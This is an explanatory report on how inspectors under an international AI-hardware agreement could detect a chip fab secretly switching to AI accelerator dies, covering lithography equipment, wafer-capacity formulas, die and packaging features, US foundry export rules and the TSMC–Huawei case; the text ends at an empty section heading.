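# Physical signs that a chip factory is making AI accelerators

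## What do the machines in a fab show about what it can make?

Machines account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, a factory that builds chips on silicon wafers, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a US House subcommittee. The best machines come from a few suppliers, and a fab's owner cannot replace them quickly. An international agreement that limited AI hardware would need inspectors to check that a fab declared for phone or car chips had not switched to AI accelerators, the chip packages that train and run AI models in data centres. They would therefore want an equipment list early on. They can use it to narrow down the process node, meaning the generation of manufacturing technology (a name like "5 nm-class" is a label, not a measured length), and to estimate an upper limit on the number of wafers the fab can process.

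The running example is a hypothetical 5 nm-class line that is declared for phone chips and has 20,000 wafer starts a month, meaning that 20,000 blank wafers enter production each month. Its owner secretly uses part of the line to make logic dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer, for 100,000 accelerators. Each accelerator has two 800 mm² logic dies, with eight stacks of fast, high-bandwidth memory beside them.

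### What each machine does

A fab builds a chip layer by layer. A lithography scanner projects the pattern of one layer from a photomask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etch machines then cut that pattern into the material underneath with ionised gas. Deposition machines add new films, the finest of them one atomic layer at a time. Ion implanters shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Measurement machines use electron beams, X-rays or light to check the size and position of the structures. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times.

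Two types of scanner matter here: deep ultraviolet (DUV) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion scanners, use 193 nm light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. According to McGuire, an EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser 50,000 times a second at droplets of molten tin inside a vacuum chamber the size of a bus, and moving one machine takes three Boeing 747s. A resident inspector would probably notice if one were brought in. DUV scanners are smaller and far more common, and they still pattern most layers of every modern chip, including chips from fabs that own EUV machines.

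### How the mix changes with the node

EUV entered volume production in 2019 on N7+, a variant of the 7 nm-class technology of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the largest contract chipmaker. The number of layers that need EUV has risen since then. The fullest public list of these counts is in *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* (November 2024), from the analyst newsletter Silicon Matter. It broadly agrees with the figures in van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* (around 2020), which came partly from what ASML's chief executive had told investors. TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) covers Samsung, relaying a Korean trade publication.

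| Node class | EUV layers | DUV layers (TSMC) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (TSMC N7+, N6) | 4–5 | 75–80 | Silicon Matter; van Gerven has up to 4 for N7+ |
| 5 nm (TSMC N5) | 14–15 | 50–55 | Silicon Matter; van Gerven has up to 14 |
| 3 nm (TSMC N3) | 20–25 | 30–40 | Silicon Matter; van Gerven has over 20 |
| 3 nm (Samsung) | 20 | – | TrendForce |
| 2 nm (TSMC N2) | 20 or more | – | Silicon Matter |
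| 2 nm (Samsung) | high 20s | – | TrendForce |

None of these numbers comes from the chipmakers' own documents, so an error of a few layers is quite possible. ASML's own average is consistent with them. *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024), presented at the company's 2024 investor day, gives an average of 19–21 EUV exposures for logic of the 7 nm class and below in 2025, and 25–30 in 2030. It counts each exposure on ASML's newest "High-NA" machines, which print finer detail, as two ordinary ones.

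The table implies a ratio of EUV to DUV layers for each process, which inspectors could look for in a fab's machines. A 7 nm-class fab of this type prints about one EUV layer for every sixteen DUV layers, compared with about one for every three and a half at 5 nm and one for every one and a half at 3 nm. A fab that moves from N6 to N5 at constant output needs roughly three times the EUV capacity and can retire perhaps a third of its DUV capacity, a change that would show in a machine count. The sign is much weaker between 3 nm and 2 nm, because a newer process can need less EUV time than an older one. TSMC cut its second 3 nm process, N3E, to 19 or 20 EUV layers, according to Silicon Matter, and Byrne noted in *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node* that it also exposes fewer of those layers twice.

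The scanner model is a second clue. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists the NXE:3400C for 7 and 5 nm production, the NXE:3600D for 5 and 3 nm, and the NXE:3800E for 2 nm. An NXE:3800E in a fab declared as 7 nm-class would need explaining, although the owner could be using the new machine to make old designs.

EUV scanners do not prove that a fab makes logic chips, because memory makers use them too. Harchandani put the average for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at 5 EUV exposures in 2025 and 7–10 in 2030. A site with only a few EUV scanners could be a 7 nm-class logic fab or a memory fab, and inspectors would have to look at the rest of the equipment to tell which.

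### Fine layers without EUV

A scanner's light and optics limit how close together it can print lines. The finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need lines much closer together than immersion DUV can print in a single exposure. A fab without EUV makes these layers by multi-patterning, which builds each layer through several rounds of printing, deposition and etching.

The simplest way to print lines closer together than one exposure allows is to split the pattern. The fab prints every second line, etches it, then prints the lines in between and etches again. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. Each extra round adds an exposure, and the scanner has to place the second pattern between the lines of the first to within a few nanometres, so the fab also has to measure more.

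The other way prints once and lets deposited films multiply the lines. A good example comes from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and its newest process in production, called N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a phone processor and measured its fins, the upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors. The fins stood about 32 nm apart. From their spacing in two parts of the chip, the team worked out that SMIC had printed a pattern with a 128 nm repeat and then quadrupled it. In simplified textbook form, the sequence runs like this:

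1. The fab deposits a hard protective film on the silicon, and two sacrificial films on top of that.
2. A DUV scanner prints lines 128 nm apart, and an etch machine cuts the upper sacrificial film into ridges.
3. A deposition machine coats the ridges with a thin, even film. An etch machine removes the film from all flat surfaces, so that it survives only on the two sides of each ridge.
4. Another etch takes the ridges away. Two thin walls remain for each printed line, 64 nm apart.
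5. An etch copies the walls into the lower sacrificial film, and the fab repeats the coating, the flat etch and the removal. The lines now stand 32 nm apart.
6. An etch transfers them to the hard film. A second exposure and another etch cut off the lines that the design does not want.
7. A last etch carries the pattern into the silicon.

Counting the steps gives a rough comparison for one fine layer. The counts are schematic, and a real process has more of everything.

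| Method | Exposures | Depositions | Etches | Deposition and etch steps per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One EUV exposure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Split pattern, two DUV exposures | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Quadrupling, with one cut | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

A high ratio of etch and deposition machines to scanners is a sign of advanced production without EUV when a fab uses quadrupling. This does not hold for split patterns, because splitting also adds scanner work and may even lower the ratio. A fab without EUV uses both methods, on different layers. It is therefore safer to compare etch and deposition capacity with the declared number of wafers, since both methods need more etch and deposition steps per wafer. This comparison is inferred from process engineering, and no inspectorate has tried it on a real fab.

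Silicon Matter reports that EUV lets makers of DRAM for high-bandwidth memory drop more than 100 of some 700–750 process steps. If logic production is at all similar, the machines in a fab without EUV would differ from those in an EUV fab by only tens of per cent, and ordinary differences between companies could hide part of that.

Flash memory fabs can also mislead inspectors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put lithography at only 10–12% of equipment cost in these fabs, the lowest share of any major chip type, so even an honestly declared flash fab has a large share of etch and deposition equipment. The sign is most useful for checking a specific declaration. A fab declared as making 28 nm-class logic has hardly any use for quadruple patterning. If it has the etch and deposition machines for that process alongside a row of immersion scanners, its owner should have to explain why.

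### SMIC as the test case

A fab can make 7 nm-class chips without an EUV machine, and SMIC sold its first in 2022. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) reports that SMIC's second version, N+2, reached volume production in 2023. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the third, N+3, from the Kirin 9030 processor in a new Huawei phone. Some layers apparently go through as many as four exposures, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) gives N+3's estimated density as 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which uses EUV.

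Sources disagree on whether this amounts to 5 nm-class production. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China still could not make 5 nm chips without EUV. A TechInsights analyst quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* called N+3 substantially less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes and expected "significant yield challenges", yield being the share of dies that work. There is less doubt that Chinese chipmaking is advancing. Tom's Hardware reports the teardown team's view that a successor, N+4, could come close to TSMC's N5 in density, and DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) mentions Chinese researchers who have outlined a DUV route to transistors below the 3 nm class. An agreement that treated a lack of EUV as proof that a fab cannot make accelerators would already be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B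 quarter and hikes wafer prices*, from August 2026, describes SMIC as the only domestic source of silicon for the accelerators of Huawei (the Ascend line) and Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed public estimate of the machines behind this. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024. Chinese buyers took about 70% of its immersion sales, or close to 90 machines. Most belong to a series that handles 275–330 wafers an hour, so one machine running nonstop could make about 2.4 million passes a year. The paper counts more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm-class chip, of which the dozen or so most critical need doubling or quadrupling on DUV. It estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per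 wafer as TSMC does with EUV. For the 5 nm process that SMIC is developing, it cites costs 40–50% above TSMC's and yields as low as 20%.

The paper concludes that the 2024 purchases alone could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafer starts, which looks generous. Ninety machines, each capable of 2.4 million passes a year, could process about 2 million wafers a year if they ran 75% of the time and each wafer needed 80 passes. Many of the machines surely went to fabs that make much older kinds of chip. The paper also argues for tighter export controls, and a high estimate supports that argument.

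Even the lower figure far exceeds what Huawei needs for its accelerator dies. The same source reports that Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of 800 mm² after losses at the round edge. At a yield of 20%, 12 of them work, so 1.6 million good dies take about 133,000 wafers. Even at that pessimistic yield, the scanners that Chinese firms bought in a single year could print some fifteen times as many wafers as Huawei's target requires. Yet *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) names SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Something other than the national stock of scanners must be limiting output, plausibly the other machines, process know-how, or competing uses for the scanners. An inspector who relies on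 a count of scanners could therefore greatly overestimate real advanced output.

### Machines that mark a newer transistor

Some equipment indicates the kind of transistor a fab intends to build. "Gate-all-around" designs are replacing the fins of the 7 and 5 nm classes. In these designs, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon. To build them, a fab first grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium crystal (epitaxy). A selective etch then removes the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended. Atomic layer deposition fills the narrow gaps between the sheets with insulator and metal. Some makers also move the power wiring to the back of the chip. To do this, they bond the finished wafer face down to a second one and grind the original silicon thin. Tom's Hardware notes that Intel's 18A process has both features.

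Fin-based fabs already use epitaxy and atomic layer deposition, and makers of image sensors and flash memory routinely bond wafers, so the most telling of the four steps is the selective removal of silicon-germanium. A marked growth in epitaxy capacity is the next most telling sign. This ranking is a judgement based on how engineers build the transistor and has not been tested. It would help inspectors notice that a 5 nm-class fab is preparing for 2 nm, but it would not help with the running example, because an accelerator with 5 nm-class dies needs none of this equipment.

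### How much warning new machines give

When a violation does require new machines, orders for them are the earliest sign. Reuters reported in September 2026 that ASML's standard EUV machines, which cost about $200 million each, were nearly sold out through 2027. A fab that ordered one now would probably wait until 2028, unless it found a used machine or moved one from a sister site. DIGITIMES reported the same month that shortages of other equipment could also slow the expansion of capacity.

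After a machine is delivered, engineers install it and then qualify it, a trial period in which they show that it prints good wafers at the intended rate. Firm public figures for how long this takes with a standard scanner are hard to find, but the record of new generations gives an upper limit. ASML shipped the first High-NA machine in 2023, and by September 2026 Intel, its first user, said the machines were meeting its standards for throughput and reliability, according to Reuters. TSMC plans to use them in production only from 2030. When ordinary EUV was new, van Gerven expected it to need up to three years to become as mature as DUV. A familiar model on a line that already runs the same type should take far less time. Several months is a reasonable planning assumption, but inspectors should replace it with figures from real fabs' installation records before anyone uses it to set a deadline.

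Suppliers know more about these machines than customs officers do. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, cites an industry expert who says ASML has to service its machines about every six months. The company therefore regularly sees which machines exist and where they are. Its records should cover nearly all EUV machines, but they are less complete for immersion scanners, because Japanese firms also sell them and SMIC is testing one from the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng.

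There is none of this warning time in the running example. The line already prints 5 nm-class wafers, so the owner can change products by loading different photomasks into his existing scanners, without buying a new scanner, etcher or deposition machine. New equipment is an early sign of added capacity or a change of node, but not of a change of product within the node.

### How many wafers the scanners allow

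The ceiling on output follows from a short formula, because every EUV layer of every wafer has to pass through an EUV scanner:

wafers a month = machines × wafers an hour × hours in the month × availability ÷ exposures per wafer

Availability is the share of time a scanner spends printing. If five scanners each print 120 wafers an hour, with 75% availability over a 720-hour month, and each wafer needs 15 exposures, they can process 5 × 120 × 720 × 0.75 ÷ 15 = 21,600 wafers a month, close to the 20,000 in the running example.

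The exposure count is reasonably well supported, since the published figures for 5 nm are between 14 and 15. Throughput is less certain. PhoneArena, which is not a specialist source, gives 160 wafers an hour for standard EUV in *Apple chip builder TSMC not yet ready to move to next-gen lithography*. *Inside ASML*, a post on manishklach's personal blog, attributes to ASML a figure of 195 for the NXE:3800E, with 220 planned. These ratings assume a fixed dose of light, and layers that need more light print more slowly. There is no good public number for availability, so the table uses a range. Each row changes only the inputs listed in it.

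| Inputs | Wafers a month from five scanners |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 21,600 |
| Availability of 60% | 17,300 |
| Availability of 90% | 25,900 |
| 160 wafers an hour | 28,800 |
| 195 wafers an hour | 35,100 |
| 195 wafers an hour, 14 exposures | 37,600 |
| 220 wafers an hour, 14 exposures, 90% availability | 50,900 |
| 3 nm-class, 25 exposures | 13,000 |

For a single node, the estimate ranges from about 17,000 to 51,000 wafers a month. Most of the spread comes from scanner throughput, which inspectors could narrow by recording each machine's exact model and upgrades. A more worrying problem is that an owner could hide capacity. A line with 20,000 wafer starts a month needs five scanners at 120 wafers an hour but only three at 195. An owner who declares 20,000 and runs five of the faster machines could make another 15,000 undeclared wafers a month.

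The maximum number of wafers a fab can make can also rise without new machines. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reproduces TSMC data in which the number of wafers per day from each EUV machine doubled between 2019 and 2023. At that rate, the same five scanners would have gone from 21,600 to 43,200 wafers a month. Actual output also depends on how much of its capacity a fab uses. SMIC used 68.1% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2023 and 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so each unit of capacity produced 38% more wafers.

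The same formula works for immersion scanners in a fab without EUV, but with a larger margin of error. At 275 wafers an hour and 75% availability, one scanner makes about 148,500 passes a month. A line producing 20,000 7 nm-class wafers a month would need 11 scanners if all 80 lithography steps used immersion, or 6 if older DUV machines handled half of the steps. To know which estimate applies, inspectors would need the process flow, which chipmakers guard closely.

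Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed such a ceiling in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspectors would use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to bound how many chips it could produce. They add that the presence of EUV machines would make it relatively easy to know what kind of chips a site could make. They give no formula or conversion factor, and the evasion they foresee is concealed manufacturing capacity.

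Machine count is clearly a better measure of a fab's capacity than floor area. Floor area stays the same when productivity doubles, and fabs that rely on multi-patterning need more of it per wafer, so a single factor for converting area to wafers can't work for both them and other fabs. Area is still worth recording as a check on the count, since machines the size of a bus take up a lot of space. A 5 nm-class fab with EUV can make advanced chips, but SMIC's record shows that a fab without EUV can make accelerator dies too.

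The bound's main weakness for detecting a secret switch is that it limits the number of wafers but not which chips are on them, since phone processors and accelerator dies pass through the same scanners. SMIC makes both Huawei's Kirin phone chips and the silicon for its Ascend accelerators with 7 nm-class technology. In the running example, 100,000 accelerators need 200,000 good dies. At 60 dies per wafer and a 50% yield, that takes about 6,700 wafers, less than 3% of what the line starts in a year. Spread evenly, that is about 560 wafers a month on a line that starts 20,000, and the ceiling for that line is uncertain by tens of thousands.

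## Can inspectors tell AI accelerators from other chips made on the same line?

When a 5 nm-class line switches products without changing machines, the photomasks change first, then the pattern on the wafers, and some weeks later the finished dies. Verification proposals contain very little about how inspectors should examine any of these. The comparisons below therefore rely on published chip data and ordinary manufacturing practice, and the conclusions about what an inspector could learn from them are inferences. A US export rule from January 2025 already sorts chips by process node, transistor count, memory and packaging company.

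### Masks and wafers

A photomask is a square plate about 15 cm wide. The scanner prints the mask's pattern at one-quarter scale, and the largest area it can print in one exposure, called the field, is 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². Each chip design needs its own set of masks, roughly 65 to 70 for a 5 nm-class chip, judging by the layer counts for TSMC's N5.

A new mask set is the earliest physical sign that a fab is switching to AI accelerators. Engineers often estimate a day to a day and a half of processing per mask layer, so the first wafers with a new design take about nine to fifteen weeks to finish. Inspectors who could identify a mask set on arrival would have that much warning before the first complete die. The arrival alone proves little, though, because a fab that makes only phone chips also receives new mask sets for each product and each correction to it.

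The outside of a mask reveals almost nothing about the chip either, because chipmakers fill the exposure field whatever they are making. An 800 mm² accelerator die fits into the field once, while a phone processor of about 110 mm² fits perhaps six times, with narrow lanes between the copies where a saw will later cut. Inspectors should look for these lanes on the wafer. They appear within days of the first wafer start, and are usually visible to the naked eye as a grid of large or small rectangles.

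A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and A the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the result is 88 − 24, or about 64 dies.

The table applies the formula to six dies, all made on TSMC's 5 nm-class processes. Nvidia has published the areas of its H100, gaming and NVSwitch dies, but says only that the two dies of its Blackwell accelerator are as large as the field allows. The areas of the AMD and Apple dies are widely reported figures and may be off by a few per cent.

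| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Transistors (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator: Nvidia Blackwell, one of two dies | about 800 | 64 | 104 |
| Accelerator: Nvidia H100 | 814 | 63 | 80 |
| Gaming graphics processor: Nvidia AD102 | 609 | 89 | 76 |
| Switch chip: Nvidia NVSwitch, 2022 version | 294 | 201 | 25 |
| Phone processor: Apple A16 | 113 | 562 | 16 |
| Server processor: AMD Zen 4, one of up to 12 compute dies | 71 | 916 | 6.6 |

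An accelerator die has seven times the area of a phone processor die, so an inspector could easily tell them apart with a ruler. Die area is much less useful for telling accelerators from graphics processors. The gaming die in the table is three-quarters the size of the H100, and its successor, GB202, measures 750 mm². Switch chips vary a lot in size. Nvidia gives 100 billion transistors for its Spectrum-4 network switch, more than the H100 has, so a large die would not be unusual on a line that makes switches. Some of Intel's server dies have also measured several hundred square millimetres.

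How much a large die proves therefore depends on what the owner has declared. A wafer with only 64 dies would be hard to explain innocently at a fab declared for phone chips, which are much smaller. Graphics processors can be as large as AI accelerators, so at a fab declared for those, inspectors would have to examine the circuitry inside the dies.

### Inside the die

An AI accelerator does the same arithmetic many times in parallel, so copies of one compute block cover much of its die. A phone processor has a more varied layout, with processor cores, a small graphics unit, a camera processor and often a modem. The upper layers of wiring hide these blocks on a finished die. Analysts can strip the layers off, which destroys the die, or photograph the blocks through the back of the silicon with infrared light.

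Repeated compute blocks distinguish accelerators from phone chips but not from gaming chips. The full designs of Nvidia's H100 accelerator and AD102 gaming chip each contain 144 of these blocks, so an inspector who counted them would get the same number for both.

The memory connections are a better sign. Most large accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the logic die. In the HBM3 generation, each stack has 1,024 data lines. Each accelerator in the running example has eight stacks, four for each logic die, so each logic die has 4,096 data lines to memory if they use HBM3. The AD102, which uses ordinary graphics memory, has 384. To fit so many connections, the designer has to reserve long strips at the edges of the die and place the bumps there, the tiny solder contacts that join the die to whatever lies beneath it, very close together. Bumps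 for HBM are roughly 40 to 55 µm apart, compared with 130 to 150 µm for many ordinary chips, a difference that can be seen with a low-power microscope.

Even if the bumps are added at another site, their spacing is already set when the wafer leaves the fab, because the last layers the fab prints include the openings or pads where the bumps will sit.

| Feature | Accelerator die with HBM | Phone processor | What an inspector needs |
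|---|---|---|---|
| Saw lanes | One die per field | About six dies per field | The naked eye |
| Contact spacing | Dense areas along the edges | Coarser, with no HBM strips | A low-power microscope |
| Compute blocks | One block repeated across much of the die | Many different blocks | Infrared imaging, or a die to take apart |
| Speed and number formats | Built for AI arithmetic | Mixed uses | The design file, or tests on a working chip |

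Wafer testing provides another clue. Before the wafer is cut, a machine presses a card of fine needles onto each die to test it electrically. The needles match the contact pattern of only one chip design, so a card for an 800 mm² die can reveal a new product even if the inspector never sees the wafer. The owner has to order the card before the first wafers are finished. Large dies also take longer to test and need more power and cooling.

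The testers themselves would not stand out. At an assumed five minutes per die, four testers could test the roughly 280,000 dies on the running example's accelerator wafers in a year. Many fabs also send their wafers to outside companies for testing, so an inspector at one of those fabs would see neither the probe card nor the tester.

A design file contains every shape on every layer of a chip, but working out the chip's performance from it is hard, according to the explanation of the US rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The same document notes that contracts can bar a chipmaker from analysing a customer's file. Inspectors would face both problems, along with the file owners' worries about trade secrets.

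### What the switch would take

If 70% of the dies work, each wafer yields 45 good ones, so the 200,000 dies in the running example take about 4,400 wafers. The earlier estimate of 6,700 wafers assumed a 50% yield.

Those 4,400 wafers are 22% of one month's starts but only 1.9% of a year's. Making them all in one month would displace more than a fifth of that month's phone chips, which customers would notice. Spread over a year, they come to about 370 wafers a month. At a 20% yield, the low figure for SMIC's 5 nm process, the total rises to 15,600 wafers, or 6.5% of a year's starts.

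Counting the chips that leave the fab would not reliably expose an owner who gradually diverts wafers to AI accelerators. If defects land at random, a process that yields 70% on 800 mm² dies should yield about 95% on phone processors. Moving 4,400 wafers to accelerators would then reduce phone chip output by some 2.4 million, out of about 128 million a year. A fab making only phone chips would lose about as many if its yield slipped from 95% to 93%.

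Individual wafers are much better evidence than the totals. An inspector who looked at any one of the 4,400 would detect the switch, but would have to look at 54 wafers on average to find one.

### The US test for chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, wrote the 2025 foundry due diligence rule for companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The Bureau had found that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that these foundries had no good way to check.

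The rule starts with a presumption. It treats any logic chip from a 16/14 nm-class process or newer, or with transistors that are not flat, as a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list or meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer. The list initially had 33 companies on it, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Otherwise, the finished package has to pass a test. Either the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), or one of 24 approved companies does. Whoever packages it then has to attest to one of the following:

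- The package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- The package has no HBM, and has fewer than 35 billion transistors if the export takes place in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029. The explanatory text gives no separate figure for 2028.

An older warning sign covered only packages with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau lowered the transistor threshold because chips with fewer than 50 billion could still reach the controlled performance level.

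The rule estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. Inspectors could easily use the same method, since they would need only a ruler and the name of the process node. Outside estimates put TSMC's N5 at around 138 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a single die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 217 mm².

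Applied to the dies in the table above, the method gives these results:

| Product | Estimated transistors in the package (billion) | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell accelerator, two dies | 221 | No |
| H100 accelerator | 112 | No |
| AMD server processor, 12 compute dies only | 118 | No |
| AD102 gaming chip | 84 | No |
| NVSwitch | 41 | No |
| Apple A16 phone processor | 16 | Yes |

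Only the phone processor passes. The NVSwitch has 25 billion transistors but fails, because the count assumes the maximum density the process allows, and designers rarely pack a die that tightly. On older processes, the test can instead pass chips it should fail. A 16 nm-class process fits perhaps 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even a die that filled the whole field would count as 25 billion and pass.

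The transistor test separates large packages from small ones, and the rule relies on trusted designers to sort out the rest. An agreement that limits accelerators could not rely on designers in the same way, because the approved list covers companies trusted with advanced chips, including Nvidia and AMD, whether or not their chips are accelerators. The node criterion does not help on a single line either, because every chip there is made at the same node.

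The rule's status was unclear for more than a year. In May 2025 the US government said it would not enforce a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained that this left foundries' duties in doubt as well. He also wrote that foundries had generally complied with the requirements. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026, in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*.

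The presumption is now in force in a stricter form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in certain countries, including China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a designer or its parent company is in one of these countries, attesting to the finished package generally no longer helps, because the designer itself must be approved or authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that advanced-chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized.

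The change soon affected ordinary products. TSMC paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked them, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. A source in that report said the rule reached phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. An international agreement with a similarly broad presumption would probably delay legitimate products too, so inspectors would need a quick way to clear them.

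### How Huawei's dies got through TSMC

The US rule followed a case in which a foundry made accelerator dies for a banned customer. TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerator on its N7+ process until US restrictions stopped it in September 2020. The Japan Times (2024) reported in October that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart a newer Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US Commerce Department.

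TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer suspected of acting for Huawei. Sophgo had ordered a chip that closely resembled Huawei's Ascend 910, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*; Sophgo denied any link to Huawei. Reports differ on how much TSMC spotted by itself. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* says TSMC promptly reported a suspicious order that resembled the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* says TSMC uncovered the plan and refused the work. By then, TSMC had evidently already made a large number of dies. Moolenaar's letter puts the number in the millions over 2023 and 2024. Notebookcheck, a secondary source, reports enough for nearly three million Ascend chips and says a later teardown also found TSMC dies in the newer 910C.

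These orders were large. If the dies measured between 450 and 800 mm² and 70% of them worked, making three million good ones took between 34,000 and 67,000 wafers, at least seven times as many as in the running example.

TSMC was in a good position to notice the resemblance, since it knew the node and die area, had printed the contact pattern, and had made the earlier Ascend chip itself. Comparing each new order with layouts of known accelerators might have caught the resemblance before the first wafer start, although there is no public record of whether TSMC did this. A foundry that ships bare dies cannot see the finished package, where HBM is joined to the logic die. It therefore cannot confirm the older warning sign, which required both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors.

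The old limit of 50 billion transistors also allowed large dies. At about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a common estimate for TSMC's first 7 nm process, 50 billion transistors would take up 549 mm², and the new limit of 30 billion would take up 330 mm². Huawei gave 456 mm² for the compute die of the original Ascend 910. At the same density, a die of that size would be under the old limit but over the new one.

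Inspectors should be careful about relying on outside analysts to expose secret production, as happened in this case. TechInsights found the match because it obtained a finished product, at least nine months after the first dies were made. A fab owner who kept 100,000 secret accelerators in his own data centres would give outside analysts nothing to take apart. The chipmaker itself would also be lying, whereas TSMC was suspected of having been deceived by its customer. The chipmaker's attestations, on which much of the US rule depends, would be worthless unless inspectors measured the dies themselves.

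### Designs that defeat the comparison

Chiplets, small dies that work together in one package, are the most serious problem for a test based on die area. AMD's MI300X accelerator, from 2023, has eight compute dies of roughly 115 mm² each, about the size of the Apple phone processor in the table. They sit on top of larger dies that contain the memory connections and can come from a different line. An inspector at the fab that makes the compute dies would find neither a large rectangle nor strips for HBM. The dies would still have repeated compute blocks, but the inspector would need infrared imaging or a teardown to see them.

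Smaller dies also require fewer wafers, because each defect spoils less silicon. Suppose the owner in the running example replaces each 800 mm² die with eight of 100 mm². The formula gives 640 dies per wafer, and the same defect density implies a yield of about 96%. The 1.6 million good dies he needs would take about 2,600 wafers instead of 4,400. If the links between the dies add 10% to their area, he would need closer to 2,900 wafers. This simplified calculation suggests that chiplets would make the switch cheaper and harder to see, though they would require a more complicated package.

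Graphics processors raise a different difficulty because the same die can be used for gaming or AI. Nvidia sells the AD102 in gaming cards and in the L40S, a data-centre card for AI, so inspectors could not tell from the die which product it was for. A fab declared for gaming chips could supply accelerators of this kind, which don't use HBM, without changing its masks. Negotiators would have to either count every die above a certain size and density as an accelerator or have inspectors follow the dies to the finished product.

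An owner could also mix designs on one mask. A field has room for a 400 mm² accelerator die and about three phone processors. Four such accelerator dies would match the silicon in one accelerator from the running example, so the owner would need 400,000 of them, or about 8,100 wafers at the same defect density. Each wafer would also carry real phone chips that the owner could sell and show to visitors. Anyone who looks closely at a whole field can see the mixture, and dies of different sizes are awkward to cut apart with a straight saw. A mixed mask does not prove cheating, however, because foundries routinely put several customers' prototypes on one mask to share the cost.

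The scanner can print patterns from different masks on different parts of the same wafer. An inspector who checked only a few dies near the edge could miss accelerators in the middle, so the check has to cover the full wafer.

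## What does advanced packaging show?

A logic die cannot yet work as an accelerator when it leaves the fab. In the running example, a packaging line still has to connect it to four stacks of HBM and a second logic die with thousands of wires. Ordinary packaging cannot make connections that dense, so accelerator makers use advanced packaging, which joins several dies in one package, either side by side or stacked. The best-known kind is TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

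Phone processors do not normally go through a CoWoS packaging line. If wafers from a fab declared for phone chips arrived at one, the owner would have to explain why. Checking these lines could also reveal accelerators made of small chiplets, which an inspector measuring chip size at the fab would miss. Engineers and market analysts have described the lines in detail, but nobody seems to have published a method for inspecting one, so the conclusions for inspectors are inferences.

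### How a CoWoS line builds an accelerator

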